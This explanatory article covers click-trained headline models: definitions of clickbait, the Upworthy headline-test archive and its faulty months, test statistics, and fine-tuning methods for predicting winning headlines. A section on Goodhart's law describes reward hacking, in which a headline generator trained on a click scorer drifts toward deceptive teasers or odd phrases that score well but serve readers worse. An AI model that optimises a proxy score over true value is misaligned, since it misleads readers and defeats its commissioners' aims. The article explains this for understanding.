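# Headline models trained to predict clicks, and the dispute over clickbait and news quality

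## Why headlines are optimised for clicks, and what counts as clickbait

A headline is the line of text above a news article, usually a very short summary. It has to tell people who read nothing else roughly what happened, and give readers a reason to open the article. Online, publishers and platforms log every time a headline appears on a screen and every time someone clicks it. They can use these logs to test headlines against one another, train software to predict which one readers will click, and train other software to write headlines that the first program scores highly. Journalists, economists and computer scientists disagree about what this does to the news. Some expect it to produce clickbait, while others see it as a way to find out what readers want.

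### How a click came to be worth money

Publishers competed for attention long before they could measure it. Munger (2019), in *All the News That's Fit to Click*, traces the attention-seeking headline to the late nineteenth century, when high-volume presses and cheap paper let big-city publishers sell copies on the street rather than by subscription. Unlike subscribers, who had already paid, passers-by had to decide whether to buy a paper from little more than its front page. In New York, Joseph Pulitzer's *World* and William Randolph Hearst's *Journal* competed for these sales in the 1890s, and their headlines grew "bigger and more outrageous", according to the Library of Congress' *The Spanish American War and the Yellow Press* (2024). A rival paper called the style "yellow journalism" in January 1897, and the name stuck. The historian W. Joseph Campbell, in Media Myth Alert's *getting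 it right about yellow journalism* (2010), objects to using the name for mere sensation. Alongside their loud headlines, the same papers ran serious reporting, including coverage of diplomacy, maps, and campaigns against monopolies and municipal corruption.

Pulitzer could count the copies he sold but not the readers of a particular story. *News Consumption in the Digital Age*, a review of the economics by Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026), explains that print publishers sold a bundle of articles at one price and could not tell which articles sold the paper. On the web, readers could choose individual articles. The first banner advertisement ran on HotWired, the online affiliate of *Wired* magazine, on 27 October 1994, according to Digiday's *‘The beginning of a giant industry’*. One of the people involved told Digiday that the advertisement was so novel that 44% of showings initially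 led to a click.

A click on a news headline now earns the publisher money from the advertisements on the page, which sell for more when the publisher can target them using the reader's past behaviour. The reader may also subscribe later. Capozza and colleagues note that because each article brings in its own advertising income, publishers have less reason to use the income from entertaining stories to fund investigations.

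American newspapers' advertising income fell from about 49 billion dollars in 2005 to under 10 billion in 2022, while payments from readers stayed near 11 billion. Capozza and colleagues think publishers still have to chase clicks despite this shift. Nearly half of the remaining advertising is digital, and advertisers pay for it according to measured engagement. Even newspapers that rely on subscriptions find new subscribers through social feeds and news aggregators, many of which use *engagement ranking*, meaning they order stories by predicted clicks, likes, comments, shares or viewing time.

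The viral sites of the 2000s and early 2010s developed under these incentives. The Huffington Post, which opened in 2005, built its own system for testing headlines in real time, Nieman Lab reported. Wu writes in *How the Media Came to Embrace Clickbait* that by 2010 the site had 24 million monthly readers, slightly fewer than The New York Times and more than The Washington Post. BuzzFeed followed, as did Upworthy, whose headlines became known for withholding information. Older newsrooms then took up headline testing. In April 2016 The Times assigned a two-person team to it, according to Digiday's *The New York Times is experimenting with mobile-specific headlines*, and Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde were able to study tests from hundreds of publishers.

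### Measuring, predicting and steering clicks

The *click-through rate* (CTR) of a headline is the number of clicks on it divided by its *impressions*, the number of times it appeared. A headline with 12 clicks on 1,000 impressions has a CTR of 1.2%. That is above the median of about 1% in the Upworthy records that Jung and An (2026) used to train their models in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*.

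A *headline test* shows different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen readers and compares the click rates. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the headline. In one Upworthy test, the headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." had a click rate of 1.20%, while "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" had a rate of 0.27%. The first headline, which leaves out the superhero's name, drew more than four times as many clicks per showing.

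Many readers see the weaker headline while a test runs. A *bandit algorithm* reduces that number by shifting traffic to the leading headline before the test ends. It might show two headlines equally often for the first 2,000 impressions, then give the leader 80% of the next 2,000, keeping some traffic on the other in case the early lead was luck.

A *headline scorer* takes the text of a headline that no reader has seen yet and returns a prediction as a number, perhaps 0.012 for the superhero headline and 0.003 for the Batman one. Many scorers start from a *language model*, a program trained on a lot of text to predict what comes next. Given "The White House budget chief expects delay in hitting debt", such a model should put most of its probability on "limit".

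The simplest way to get a prediction is to ask the model which headline readers will click, which makes it a *prompted model*. The alternative is *fine-tuning*, which continues the model's training on a smaller set of examples and adjusts its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) to fit them. Fine-tuning on click records produces a *click-trained model*. When Jung and An asked an eight-billion-parameter model about the Batman pair, it picked the losing headline, as did Anthropic's Opus 5.5. After they fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter model on clicks, it picked the winner. They chose the pair partly because it gave this result, so it illustrates the difference between the two methods but doesn't measure it.

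A scorer can also be used to train another model. Suppose a language model writes ten headlines for an article, the scorer rates them, and training makes headlines like the highly rated ones more likely. A scorer used this way is called a *reward model*. The language model gets no direct feedback from readers, and it learns to produce whatever gets a high score.

All of this relies on what people do, which often differs from what they say they want, their *stated preference*. Most respondents to the 2026 Digital News Report, a survey covering 48 markets, said they would rather read news than watch it, yet 77% had watched news video online in the previous week. Capozza and colleagues suspect that the supply of video and the way platforms rank it explain much of its growth. If so, behaviour is also an imperfect measure of preference, because people can only click on what they are shown.

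### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Editors want readers to find an article worth their time, but they can't count that directly, so they count clicks. The economist Charles Goodhart warned against relying on such substitutes in 1975, when he was writing about monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). His warning is better known as the rule that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

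In the 2014 essay *Why BuzzFeed Doesn't Do Clickbait*, Ben Smith, then BuzzFeed's editor-in-chief, compared a headline the site had run, "In Liberia, Everyone Says Ebola Cases Are Dropping", with one that might get more clicks, "You won't believe what happened to this Ebola hospital". Suppose, with invented numbers, that each headline appears 10,000 times. The plain one gets 100 clicks, and 80 of those readers are glad they opened the article. The teaser gets 200 clicks, but only 40 readers are glad they opened it, half as many as with the plain headline.

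Smith pointed out that people who scan past the plain headline still learn something about Ebola in Liberia, while people who scan past the teaser learn nothing. At a typical click-through rate of 1%, ninety-nine showings in a hundred end without a click, so most of the people a headline informs never open the article. The click-through rate counts all of them as failures. The rate also doesn't measure whether people who do click are disappointed. Wu quotes Ky Harlin, BuzzFeed's lead data scientist, as saying that curiosity is usually enough to get a click, but the person who clicks may not like what they find.

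*Reward hacking* is Goodhart's law at work in the training of a model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define it through the gap between two quantities. For an article *x* and a headline *y*, let *V*(*x*, *y*) be the headline's true value to the people who commissioned the model, which nobody observes, and let *S*(*x*, *y*) be the score used in training, here the predicted click-through rate. The gap is

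Δ(*x*, *y*) = *V*(*x*, *y*) − *S*(*x*, *y*).

Training makes headlines with a high *S* more probable. Reward hacking occurs when this shifts the model towards headlines with a high *S* but a lower *V* than before, as when the teaser replaces the plain Ebola headline. The harm comes from differences in ranking, because when *S* and *V* rank two headlines in opposite orders, more training favours the one with the lower *V*.

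At first, clicks and value to readers tend to rise together, since a clearer, livelier headline improves both. But according to Wang and colleagues, stronger optimisation pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial cues dominate the score. A headline model could then exploit the scorer's mistakes, producing odd phrases that score well but that no reader would click.

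Even a perfectly accurate scorer would recommend a clickbait teaser, because the teaser does get clicks. The fault lies in choosing clicks as the goal. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives a similar example of reward hacking, in which social media feeds promote emotionally extreme posts because these raise engagement.

### Four ways to define clickbait

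The word "clickbait" is much newer than the practice. *Click it or Leave it* (2026) dates its spread to the mid-2000s, while Merriam-Webster, which added it in 2015, puts its first use in 2010. When Smith's essay appeared, the trade publication Digiday remarked in *many many ways publishers define clickbait* that ten people would probably give ten different definitions. Broadly, clickbait is a headline that wins clicks by withholding, exaggerating or misstating what the article says, but people disagree about which of these is essential.

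In *Te Ahorré Un Click* (Spanish for "Saved You A Click"), Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025) define clickbait as a headline that deliberately omits part of the information to make readers curious enough to click. Nobody can see a writer's intentions, so in practice they ask whether the headline leaves out something that its usual readers could not fill in from context. "A Real Madrid player tested positive for coronavirus" before a match is clickbait, because the player's identity is the news. A headline announcing that a crocodile ate two sharks on an Australian beach is lurid but not clickbait, because it leaves nothing out. People who applied this definition to the same tweets agreed with each other more often than labellers in earlier studies had, but the definition also covers some good journalism. An Argentine headline inviting readers to find out the day's unofficial dollar price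 counts as clickbait, even though the article gives the price.

Other researchers associate clickbait with exaggeration, and some treat it as a synonym for sensationalism, as Mordecki and colleagues acknowledge. This is the sense that links clickbait to the yellow press.

Smith defines clickbait as a headline that deceives readers about the article. He borrowed the comedian Jon Stewart's image of a carnival barker who promises a three-legged man and shows the customer a man with a crutch. Under this definition, a headline can be as enticing as possible, provided the article delivers what was promised. The definition suited Smith, whose site Wu calls the "undisputed king of clickbait", but deception is what readers resent.

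Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, treat clickbait as an ordinary headline device taken too far rather than a separate category. By their definition, a headline can leave some detail for the article, but it becomes clickbait if it hides the essential fact or describes a minor event in strong wording that would suit a momentous one. Applying their test requires the article as well as the headline, because it depends partly on *faithfulness*, the degree to which the article supports the headline's claims.

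The definitions classify some headlines differently. The first row below is a neutral headline that Aperstein and colleagues took from a collection of Reuters news. The other rows are invented rewrites of it, with how each would be classified under each definition.

| Headline | Withholding | Deception | Device taken too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland urges voters to keep the fee for public broadcasters | No | No | No |
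| Switzerland has one request for its voters | Yes | No, if the article gives the request | Yes |
| Switzerland begs voters to save public broadcasting from ruin | No | Yes, if the article has no begging or ruin in it | Yes |
| Switzerland to scrap the fee for public broadcasters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Why Switzerland wants voters to keep the broadcasting fee | Yes | No | No |

The last row is the most troublesome, because a scorer that favours "why" headlines produces clickbait under the first definition and acceptable journalism under the other two. A finding that click optimisation increases clickbait therefore means little unless we know how the researchers defined clickbait. The devices are also hard to separate in practice. Aperstein and colleagues told a language model to withhold the essential details of a story about the American debt limit, and it wrote that the budget chief "reveals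 shocking delay", which gives the news away and exaggerates it. When told to exaggerate the effects of a North Carolina law, it wrote "You won't believe the impact", which withholds the effects.

### The dispute

Critics say that optimising headlines for clicks rewards sensationalism, because readers click before they can judge the article. Capozza and colleagues warn that it may cater to short-term impulses at the expense of deeper preferences, and that costly investigative work is likely to suffer. Readers who feel tricked may also stop believing what they read, as the Library of Congress reports that readers of the yellow press eventually did.

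Defenders reply that an unread article informs nobody. Chartbeat, which sells headline-testing software and so has a stake in the answer, argues that readers have to get to the article somehow. Testing also replaces editors' guesses about their audience with evidence of what readers want, and it can help an important story get read by replacing a dull headline. Capozza and colleagues partly agree. They argue that measuring engagement better helps readers when it closely tracks what they value, because they spend less effort finding things worth reading.

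## Upworthy's headline experiments and what drew clicks

Publishers rarely release the results of their headline tests. The main exception is Upworthy, the site behind the superhero headlines above. It launched in 2012 to find large audiences for "stuff that matters". By the end of 2013, people were sharing its articles on Facebook more often than those of all mainstream American media combined, according to *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021). Good Worldwide, which merged with Upworthy in 2017, later gave these researchers Upworthy's records. Their archive covers every headline test from 24 January 2013 to 30 April 2015, and dozens of researchers have used it to study what makes people click.

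### How Upworthy ran a test

Upworthy's writers looked for videos and stories already online that they thought could reach more people with better promotion. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for each one, according to *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023), and the most promising went into a test. A test compared four or five *packages* on average, each with a headline, an image and sometimes a short excerpt.

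Upworthy ran the tests on its own pages. When someone opened an article, the site's software picked one package at random and suggested it as further reading in the sidebar or at the foot of the page. Upworthy ran only one test at a time across the whole site. A package counted as shown even if the reader never scrolled far enough to see it. This lowered all the click rates but kept the comparison between packages fair.

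Editors followed the results on a dashboard and stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough. They then published one of the packages, or wrote new ones and tested again.

### The archive and its faulty months

The archive holds 32,487 tests, with 150,817 packages, about 538 million impressions and 8.2 million clicks. It includes the text of each headline and its counts, but not the images, any data on individual readers, or any record of what readers of a particular package did after they clicked.

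Two columns in Upworthy's data could mislead anyone looking for training data. The "winner" column marks the package that editors chose to publish, which didn't always have the highest click rate. The "significance" column compares a package with packages from earlier tests, using a formula that Upworthy's engineers kept changing, and doesn't measure statistical significance.

Matias and colleagues split the tests into an exploratory set of 4,873, a confirmatory set of 22,743 and a reserve of 4,871. At first they released the confirmatory set only to researchers whose analysis plans had passed peer review. This made it harder to test dozens of headline features and report only the few that happened to work.

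In 2023 a scientist told the archive's creators that some tests had shown certain packages more often than others, as Matias (2024) recounts on the archive's website. When software assigns readers to four packages at random, each should get close to a quarter of the impressions. The shares in the suspect tests were too uneven for random assignment, and the problem occurred only between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014.

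Matias's best guess is that the fault lay in a cache, which stores copies of pages so that a site can handle bursts of visitors. Upworthy's software was still choosing packages at random, but the cache apparently stored a page containing one package and sent it to everyone until the copy expired, then did the same with the next package. The engineers Matias spoke to couldn't remember a specific fault, but the imbalance varied with the hour a test began, as it would if a cache expired on a schedule.

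If this is right, the packages ran one after another rather than at the same time, and Upworthy's audience could change between them. Staff told Matias and colleagues that a widely shared article about a celebrity could fill the site with that person's fans for a day. If one headline ran while the fans were there and another after they had left, the change in audience could explain the difference in clicks.

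Matias, Munger and colleagues issued a formal correction covering 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive, and now discourage researchers from using those tests to study cause and effect. They contacted seven teams that had published causal findings from the data. The teams repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of the findings changed materially. Matias points out that a result based on more than 25,000 tests is hard to overturn by removing a few thousand of them.

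### How much one test can show

Suppose one headline gets 19 clicks from 3,017 impressions and another gets 26 clicks from 2,974. An editor might well publish the second, because its click-through rate is nearly 39% higher (0.874% versus 0.630%).

A *two-proportion test* measures how surprising that lead would be if the headlines were equally good. In that case, the best estimate of their shared click rate would be all the clicks divided by all the impressions:

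*p* = (19 + 26) / (3,017 + 2,974) = 0.751%.

The next step is the standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that luck alone would produce between two samples this large:

SE = √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/3,017 + 1/2,974)] = 0.223 percentage points.

Dividing the observed gap of 0.244 percentage points by its standard error gives *z* ≈ 1.1. By convention, a difference is statistically significant when *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the headlines were equally good, that would happen 5% of the time, and a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, would happen about 27% of the time, so chance could easily explain the lead. The counts are compatible with the second headline being anywhere from 0.19 points worse to 0.68 points better.

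Most tests in the archive have this problem to some degree. The average package had 3,569 impressions and 54 clicks, according to *LOLA* (2024), which uses the archive to develop a more efficient way of testing headlines. If two headlines each get that many impressions and one gets 54 clicks, the other needs 77, over 40% more, for the difference to be statistically significant. Even 77 is too low for Upworthy's tests, because the calculation assumes that the number of impressions was fixed in advance. Editors who keep checking the dashboard are more likely to see a convincing lead that is due to luck.

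Anyone training a headline scorer on these records therefore has to decide what counts as a winner. Calling the 26-click headline the winner would teach the model a preference with hardly any evidence behind it. For their evaluation, Jung and An dropped tests in which no pair of headlines differed significantly in click rate, then took the pair with the clearest difference from each remaining test. Only 67% of the 4,305 tests they had set aside for evaluation remained.

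This filter keeps some pairs that differ only by chance. Four equally good headlines make six pairs, and about one time in five at least one of those pairs will look significant by chance. The filter also tends to select pairs in which chance has exaggerated a real difference. As an alternative, Jung and An also trained on the counts themselves, so that a split of 26 to 19 affects the model much less than a split of 260 to 190.

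Neither approach can correct the data from the faulty months, because more impressions don't help if the headlines had different audiences. Jung and An left those months out, as did *TEA-Time* (2026), a study of whether experimental results from one period apply to another.

### Negative words

Robertson and colleagues tested a version of the old newsroom rule "If it bleeds, it leads." According to Upworthy's article about the study, two teams had the same idea, submitted their papers to the same publisher at the same time, and then combined them.

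Researchers analyzed 12,448 Upworthy tests from the confirmatory set, with 53,699 different headlines. They used a standard word list to classify words as positive or negative, then compared the click rates of headlines for the same story, adjusting for length and complexity. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

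These percentages are relative, and the absolute effects are small. At the average click rate in the study, 10,000 impressions bring 139 clicks, and a negative word adds about three more. Upworthy would have needed roughly two million impressions for each headline to detect a difference that small reliably in a single test. The researchers could detect it only because they pooled thousands of tests.

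The results for particular emotions fit the folk rule less well. Sad words raised clicks and joyful words lowered them, as Robertson and colleagues had predicted. But words associated with fear also lowered clicks, as did moral language, and the result for anger was inconclusive. In an exploratory analysis, combinations of emotions that the researchers classed as outrage or disapproval were associated with higher click rates, so it remains unclear from these experiments whether outrage attracts clicks. Robertson and colleagues suggest that anger and fear may matter more for sharing, which other people can see, than for clicking, which is private.

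Upworthy objected that a negative word doesn't make a headline negative. "5 times Jimmy Carter proved the haters wrong" contains two negative words but is favorable to Carter. The word list also wrongly counts "kind" as positive in "kind of important", a phrase from one of the example headlines that Robertson and colleagues print. The pattern held when they switched to two other word lists, so one list's quirks probably didn't produce it, but any method that scores words one at a time will misclassify some headlines.

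The marketing paper *Causal text* also points out that competing headlines usually differ in several words at once, which makes it hard to credit any single word with the extra clicks. Adding "awful" to a finished headline therefore may not produce a 2.3% gain.

The general finding seems solid. When Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the faulty tests, the results were nearly identical. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) used 24,333 pairs of headlines and also found that negative emotion words increased clicks. Its results also barely changed without the faulty tests.

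### Curiosity gaps

Upworthy was best known for the "curiosity gap", a headline that leaves out enough to make people want to read on. Its founders had an early success with a video first captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family". It drew 17 million views under a new caption, "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", according to *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025). The new caption gives more detail about the family but uses "this" in place of what the video shows.

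Experiments comparing curiosity headlines with plain summaries had produced conflicting results. Of nine published results that Aubin Le Quéré and Matias collected, three favoured the summaries, two favoured the curiosity headlines and four showed no clear difference. They suspected the effect depended on how much information the headlines already gave. Psychologists had found that people are most curious when they have a partial idea of the answer, and less curious when they have no idea or are almost certain.

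To test this, the researchers measured how vague each headline was. They used a dictionary in which people had rated words for concreteness, with "tomato" at 5 and "idea" at 1.62. They gave every name of a person, place or organisation a 5, left out most common function words, and averaged the ratings of the remaining words to score the headline. When 176 people rated a sample of 320 headlines, their average ratings correlated with the computed scores at 0.61, which is good enough for comparing thousands of headlines but not for judging a single one.

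Across 8,977 headline tests, whether concrete or vague headlines got more clicks depended on how concrete the headlines in the test were on average. When the average concreteness score was below 2.58, as in 8.7% of tests, the more concrete headlines got more clicks. When it was above 3.06, as in 50.9% of tests, the vaguer ones did. Between those scores, concreteness made no clear difference. For tests with the vaguest headlines overall, the model predicts a click rate of 0.91% for a relatively concrete headline and 0.86% for a relatively vague one. For tests with the most concrete headlines overall, it predicts 1.06% for the more concrete headline and 1.17% for the vaguer one.

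The folk rule is therefore right more often than wrong, at least for Upworthy, whose writers gave away too much far more often than too little. If clickbait means withholding information, choosing headlines by clicks would often have pushed Upworthy towards it. But concreteness only roughly indicates how much a headline withholds. The Real Madrid headline from *Te Ahorré Un Click* is quite concrete but still withholds the player's name.

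The evidence for an ideal middle level of concreteness is also weaker than the evidence from comparisons within each test. Upworthy randomly assigned readers to headlines, but it didn't randomly assign stories to have vague or concrete headlines. Stories that tend to get vague headlines may differ in other ways that affect what readers want to know.

The faulty months are unlikely to explain the result. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias both worked on the correction, and their analysis starts with 17,867 of the 22,743 confirmatory tests, about as many as would remain after removing the affected 22%. In the main text, they don't say why they used fewer tests.

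### Questions, numbers and length

Jung and An looked at 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines with a clear winner and found that headlines with question marks lost more often than those without, although some publishers believe that questions attract clicks. The correlation was modest, at −0.17. The losing Batman headline, which ended with "What gives?", fits the pattern, though the question mark may not be why it lost.

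Numerals in headlines also seem to attract clicks. Jung and An cite Peters, Markowitz and colleagues (2026), who found that numerals raised click-through rates in the archive by 5.2% after adjusting for other features, more than twice the effect of a negative word. That estimate appeared two years after the correction, but Jung and An don't mention whether it excludes the faulty tests, so it is less secure than the figure for negative words.

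The form of the number seems to matter. In the preprint *News is better "24/7" than "twenty-four/seven"*, digits in headlines attracted readers, but the same numbers written as words did not have the same effect. Written-out numbers did not outperform digits even when different fonts made them more eye-catching. The preprint's explanation is that people treat digits as a sign that a story contains useful information.

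Longer headlines also got more clicks in the analyses by Robertson and colleagues and by Gligorić and colleagues. Robertson and colleagues found that making a headline longer by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, raised the odds of a click by about 4%. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of negative words raised the odds by only 1.5%, though most discussion of the study was about negativity.

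Long headlines still needed to be easy to read. *Reading dies in complexity* (2024) found that simpler headlines won more clicks at both Upworthy and The Washington Post. The two sites together supplied more than 30,000 experiments, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Readers prefer simpler headlines unless they are journalists*. This suggests that at least one Upworthy pattern also holds for a traditional newspaper.

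Gligorić and colleagues found that the pronouns "I", "she", "he" and "they" raised clicks, while "we" lowered them. The winning superhero headline uses both "she" and "I". Using "she" without naming the person also creates a small curiosity gap, so the pronoun and curiosity results may partly come from the same headlines.

Banerjee and Urminsky (2025) conducted the widest search for such features in *The Language That Drives Engagement*. They collected predictions from many branches of psychology and from industry advice, measured each feature in the headlines' text, checked those measures against human judgments, and tested the predictions on Upworthy's experiments. The features affected clicks overall, but earlier research and industry advice often failed to predict whether a given feature would help or hurt.

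This is partly because many of the theories can predict opposite effects. Banerjee and Urminsky's 2021 draft notes, for example, that uncertainty can make people curious but can also make a message less credible, and that familiar words are easier to read while unusual ones are easier to remember. An editor could find a respectable theory to support almost any headline, which is a good reason to test headlines.

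Matias doesn't list Banerjee and Urminsky's study among those that researchers re-ran after the correction. Banerjee and Urminsky had time to remove the faulty tests before the final version came out in 2025, but anyone relying on one of its effects should check that they did. The 2021 draft used only the exploratory data and carried a warning that the final results would probably differ.

These findings support the distinction that *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) draws between clickbait as a style and clickbait as text optimised for clicks. Headlines full of question marks and moral outrage have the style, but the archive suggests that a model trained on Upworthy's clicks should instead learn to write longer, simpler and slightly gloomier headlines, perhaps containing a digit.

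### One site, ten years ago

These findings come from people who were already on Upworthy. Most had followed a link from social media, so they had clicked on one Upworthy story before the site offered them another. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias acknowledge that such readers may like vague headlines more than most people do.

The tests also compared Upworthy's headlines only with one another. They had no control group, and writers submitted the packages they expected to do best, so the archive contains few of the flat summaries a newspaper might have used. It is therefore much better evidence of which enticing headlines worked best than of how enticing headlines compare with dull ones.

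Robertson and colleagues found that headlines published later in Upworthy's testing period got markedly fewer clicks, and they suggest that the style worked best while it was new. Upworthy's current editors argue that headlines that worked in 2013 would fail now. This is plausible, but they no longer test headlines, so they have no comparable experiments to support it. A model trained on the archive learns the preferences of readers who had only just encountered this kind of headline.

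The archive is also poorly suited to identifying deceptive headlines. Upworthy defines "clickbait" much as Ben Smith did at BuzzFeed, by whether the story delivers what the headline promised, but the archive has only an excerpt and an opening sentence to check the headline against. A misleading headline and an honest one with the same click rate look equally successful in the data.

The clicks also don't show how far anyone read. Research described in the American Marketing Association's *The Challenge of Keeping an Audience Engaged* (2023) found that anxious language encourages people to keep reading an article, while sad language discourages them. Robertson and colleagues found the reverse for clicks at Upworthy, where sad words in headlines increased clicks and fearful words reduced them. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measured emotion in different texts, but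 an editor who chose sad headlines to match sad articles could gain clicks and lose readers before they finish.

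## Models that predict which headline will win

Upworthy had to show losing headlines to thousands of readers before it found the winners, while a headline scorer has to pick the winner from the text alone. Even a numeral, one of the stronger features in the archive, raised clicks by only about 5%, so a useful scorer has to combine many weak features.

### An early model built on Chartbeat's tests

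Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde (2021), in *Anticipating Attention*, trained a scorer on tests that publishers ran with Chartbeat's software between 2015 and 2020. They started with about a million tests and kept the 140,918, from 293 websites, that had English headlines and in which the software had found a statistically clear winner.

A headline at the top of a busy homepage gets more clicks than the same headline further down, so raw click rates from different tests aren't comparable. Hagar and colleagues divided each headline's click rate by the average for its test and called the result *lift*. If three headlines in a test have click rates of 2%, 6% and 4%, the average is 4% and their lifts are 0.5, 1.5 and 1.0. The median winner had a lift of 1.23.

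The researchers described each headline with 1,212 numbers. These covered its length, its reading difficulty, whether it had a question mark or named a person or place, and whether it contained any of 825 particular words. Another 300 of the numbers were the average of the headline's *word vectors*, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then estimated each headline's lift, and the headline with the highest estimate was the predicted winner.

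The model picked the winner in 61% of tests with two headlines, 47% with three and 40% with four, compared with 50%, 33% and 25% for guessing. When the researchers removed features that added nothing to the predictions, only 136 remained, and 127 came from the word vectors. Only two were individual words, "here" and "this", which often appear in phrases such as "here's why" and "this is how". Both were correlated with more clicks, though only at about 0.05, so Chartbeat's publishers also had a slight incentive to withhold information.

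Hagar and colleagues estimated how well any model could predict winners from text alone by looking at 4,698 cases in which publishers had tested the same set of headlines more than once. When the set had two headlines, the same one won every time in 74% of cases. They treated this as a rough ceiling on performance, since a model that uses only the text can't account for changes in the audience or the day's news.

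The highest accuracy a model could reach is probably above the rate at which repeated tests agree. Suppose one of two headlines wins 85% of the time. Two tests agree if that headline wins both or loses both, which happens in 0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 74% of cases. A model that always chose that headline would be right 85% of the time. Some of the disagreement may also come from small samples, because only one of the repeated tests had to have a clear winner.

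The model is now mainly of historical interest. Averaging word vectors ignores word order, so "Dog bites man" and "Man bites dog" have the same average. Hagar and colleagues suggested that newer language models might do better.

### Four ways to learn from clicks

In November 2026, Jung and An tested how much better models could predict the winning headline. They trained separate copies of one open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, on the same Upworthy records, but had each copy predict something different. The headline tests used for training all dated from before October 2014, and those used for evaluation came later. The headlines in each comparison had the same article, image and opening paragraph, so only the wording differed.

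They used a form of fine-tuning called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original eight billion parameters unchanged and trains about 44 million new ones. Each copy took at most 80 minutes to train on a single Apple computer.

The Batman pair from earlier shows what each copy had to learn. If those two headlines had been the only ones in their test, with 3,000 impressions each, their real click rates of 1.20% and 0.27% would have given the superhero headline 36 clicks and the Batman headline about 8.

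*Regressing click rates* means predicting a number for one headline at a time, here the *log-odds* of a click, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the click rate. The log-odds are −4.41 for the superhero headline and −5.91 for the Batman headline, a gap of 1.50. Jung and An subtracted the average for the test, which leaves targets of +0.75 and −0.75 and removes the effect of superhero stories being popular. Training then reduces the squared difference between prediction and target. A drawback is that a click rate based on 8 clicks counts as much as one based on 800, although it is far less certain.

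*Classifying pairs* teaches the model which headline won, but not by how much. The model reads two headlines labelled A and B, and training raises the probability it gives to the winner's letter. Jung and An used only pairs with a statistically significant difference and showed each pair in both orders so that the model couldn't learn to favour a position.

*Matching click shares* restores the size of the win. The model sees up to eight headlines from a test and assigns each a probability of being the most clicked. Training pushes those probabilities towards the headlines' actual shares of the clicks, adjusted for any difference in impressions. With equal exposure, the superhero headline's share is

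1.20 / (1.20 + 0.27) ≈ 82%,

which leaves 18% for the Batman headline. The log-odds gap gives the same answer, since 1/(1 + *e*^(−1.50)) is also about 82%. Two headlines that performed almost equally would have targets such as 52% and 48%, which teach the model that the choice hardly matters.

*Fitting counts* goes back to reading one headline at a time. The model answers "click" or "skip", and its score ℓ(*h*) for headline *h* is the log-odds of "click" against "skip". Jung and An then add a term for the article. The predicted click rate of headline *j* in test *i* is

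*r*ᵢⱼ = σ(αᵢ + ℓ(*h*ᵢⱼ)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

The term αᵢ is the article's own appeal, and every headline in the test shares it. If *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of impressions and *c*ᵢⱼ the number of clicks, training maximises

Σᵢ Σⱼ [*c*ᵢⱼ log *r*ᵢⱼ + (*n*ᵢⱼ − *c*ᵢⱼ) log(1 − *r*ᵢⱼ)].

This sum is higher when the model gives a higher probability to the clicks and skips that happened. For each test, the program first finds the value of αᵢ that makes the predicted clicks add up to the real total, which is 44 in the example. The model can then improve its fit only by dividing those 44 clicks more accurately between the headlines. Scores of +0.75 and −0.75, with α at −5.16, reproduce both headlines' click rates.

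This method turns out to be very close to matching click shares. When click rates are low, σ(*x*) is approximately *e*^*x* and log(1 − *r*) is approximately −*r*. If the headlines also have equal impressions, putting the best value of αᵢ back into the formula leaves

Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ log *s*ᵢⱼ + constant, where *s*ᵢⱼ = *e*^ℓ(*h*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ *e*^ℓ(*h*ᵢₖ).

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the share of the test's clicks that the model predicts for headline *j*. The best possible prediction for the Batman pair is still 82% to 18%, but each test is now weighted by its number of clicks, so one with 440 clicks counts ten times as much as one with 44.

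### What training on clicks added

Jung and An evaluated the models on 2,892 pairs of headlines and 4,407 complete sets. For the complete sets, they measured the *top-1 rate*, the share of sets in which the highest-scoring headline also had the highest click rate.

| Scorer | Pair accuracy | Top-1 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25.1% |
| 8B model, prompted | 53.7% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | 72.1% | not tested |
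| 8B model, regressing click rates | 82.7% | 43.4% |
| 8B model, classifying pairs | 85.5% | 45.4% |
| 8B model, matching click shares | 86.5% | 46.1% |
| 8B model, fitting counts | 87.4% | 47.0% |

Without click training, the 8B model was little better than a coin toss. All four kinds of training took it well past Opus 5.5.

The choice among the best training methods mattered much less. Jung and An expected fitting counts to beat the strongest alternative and preregistered the comparison. The method led by 0.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 2.0), so they reported that it had failed the test. When they repeated the training with different random seeds, the average lead fell to 0.4 points.

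Accuracy fell by 1.9 points when the researchers replaced the counts with plain wins and losses, so the size of each win carried some information. They also tried giving every article the same appeal, but that training run did not converge, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the article term helps.

A click-trained model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2%, so a bigger model doesn't explain the gains. The result doesn't depend on Qwen either, because Meta's Llama 3.1 8B reached 88.4% when trained on counts.

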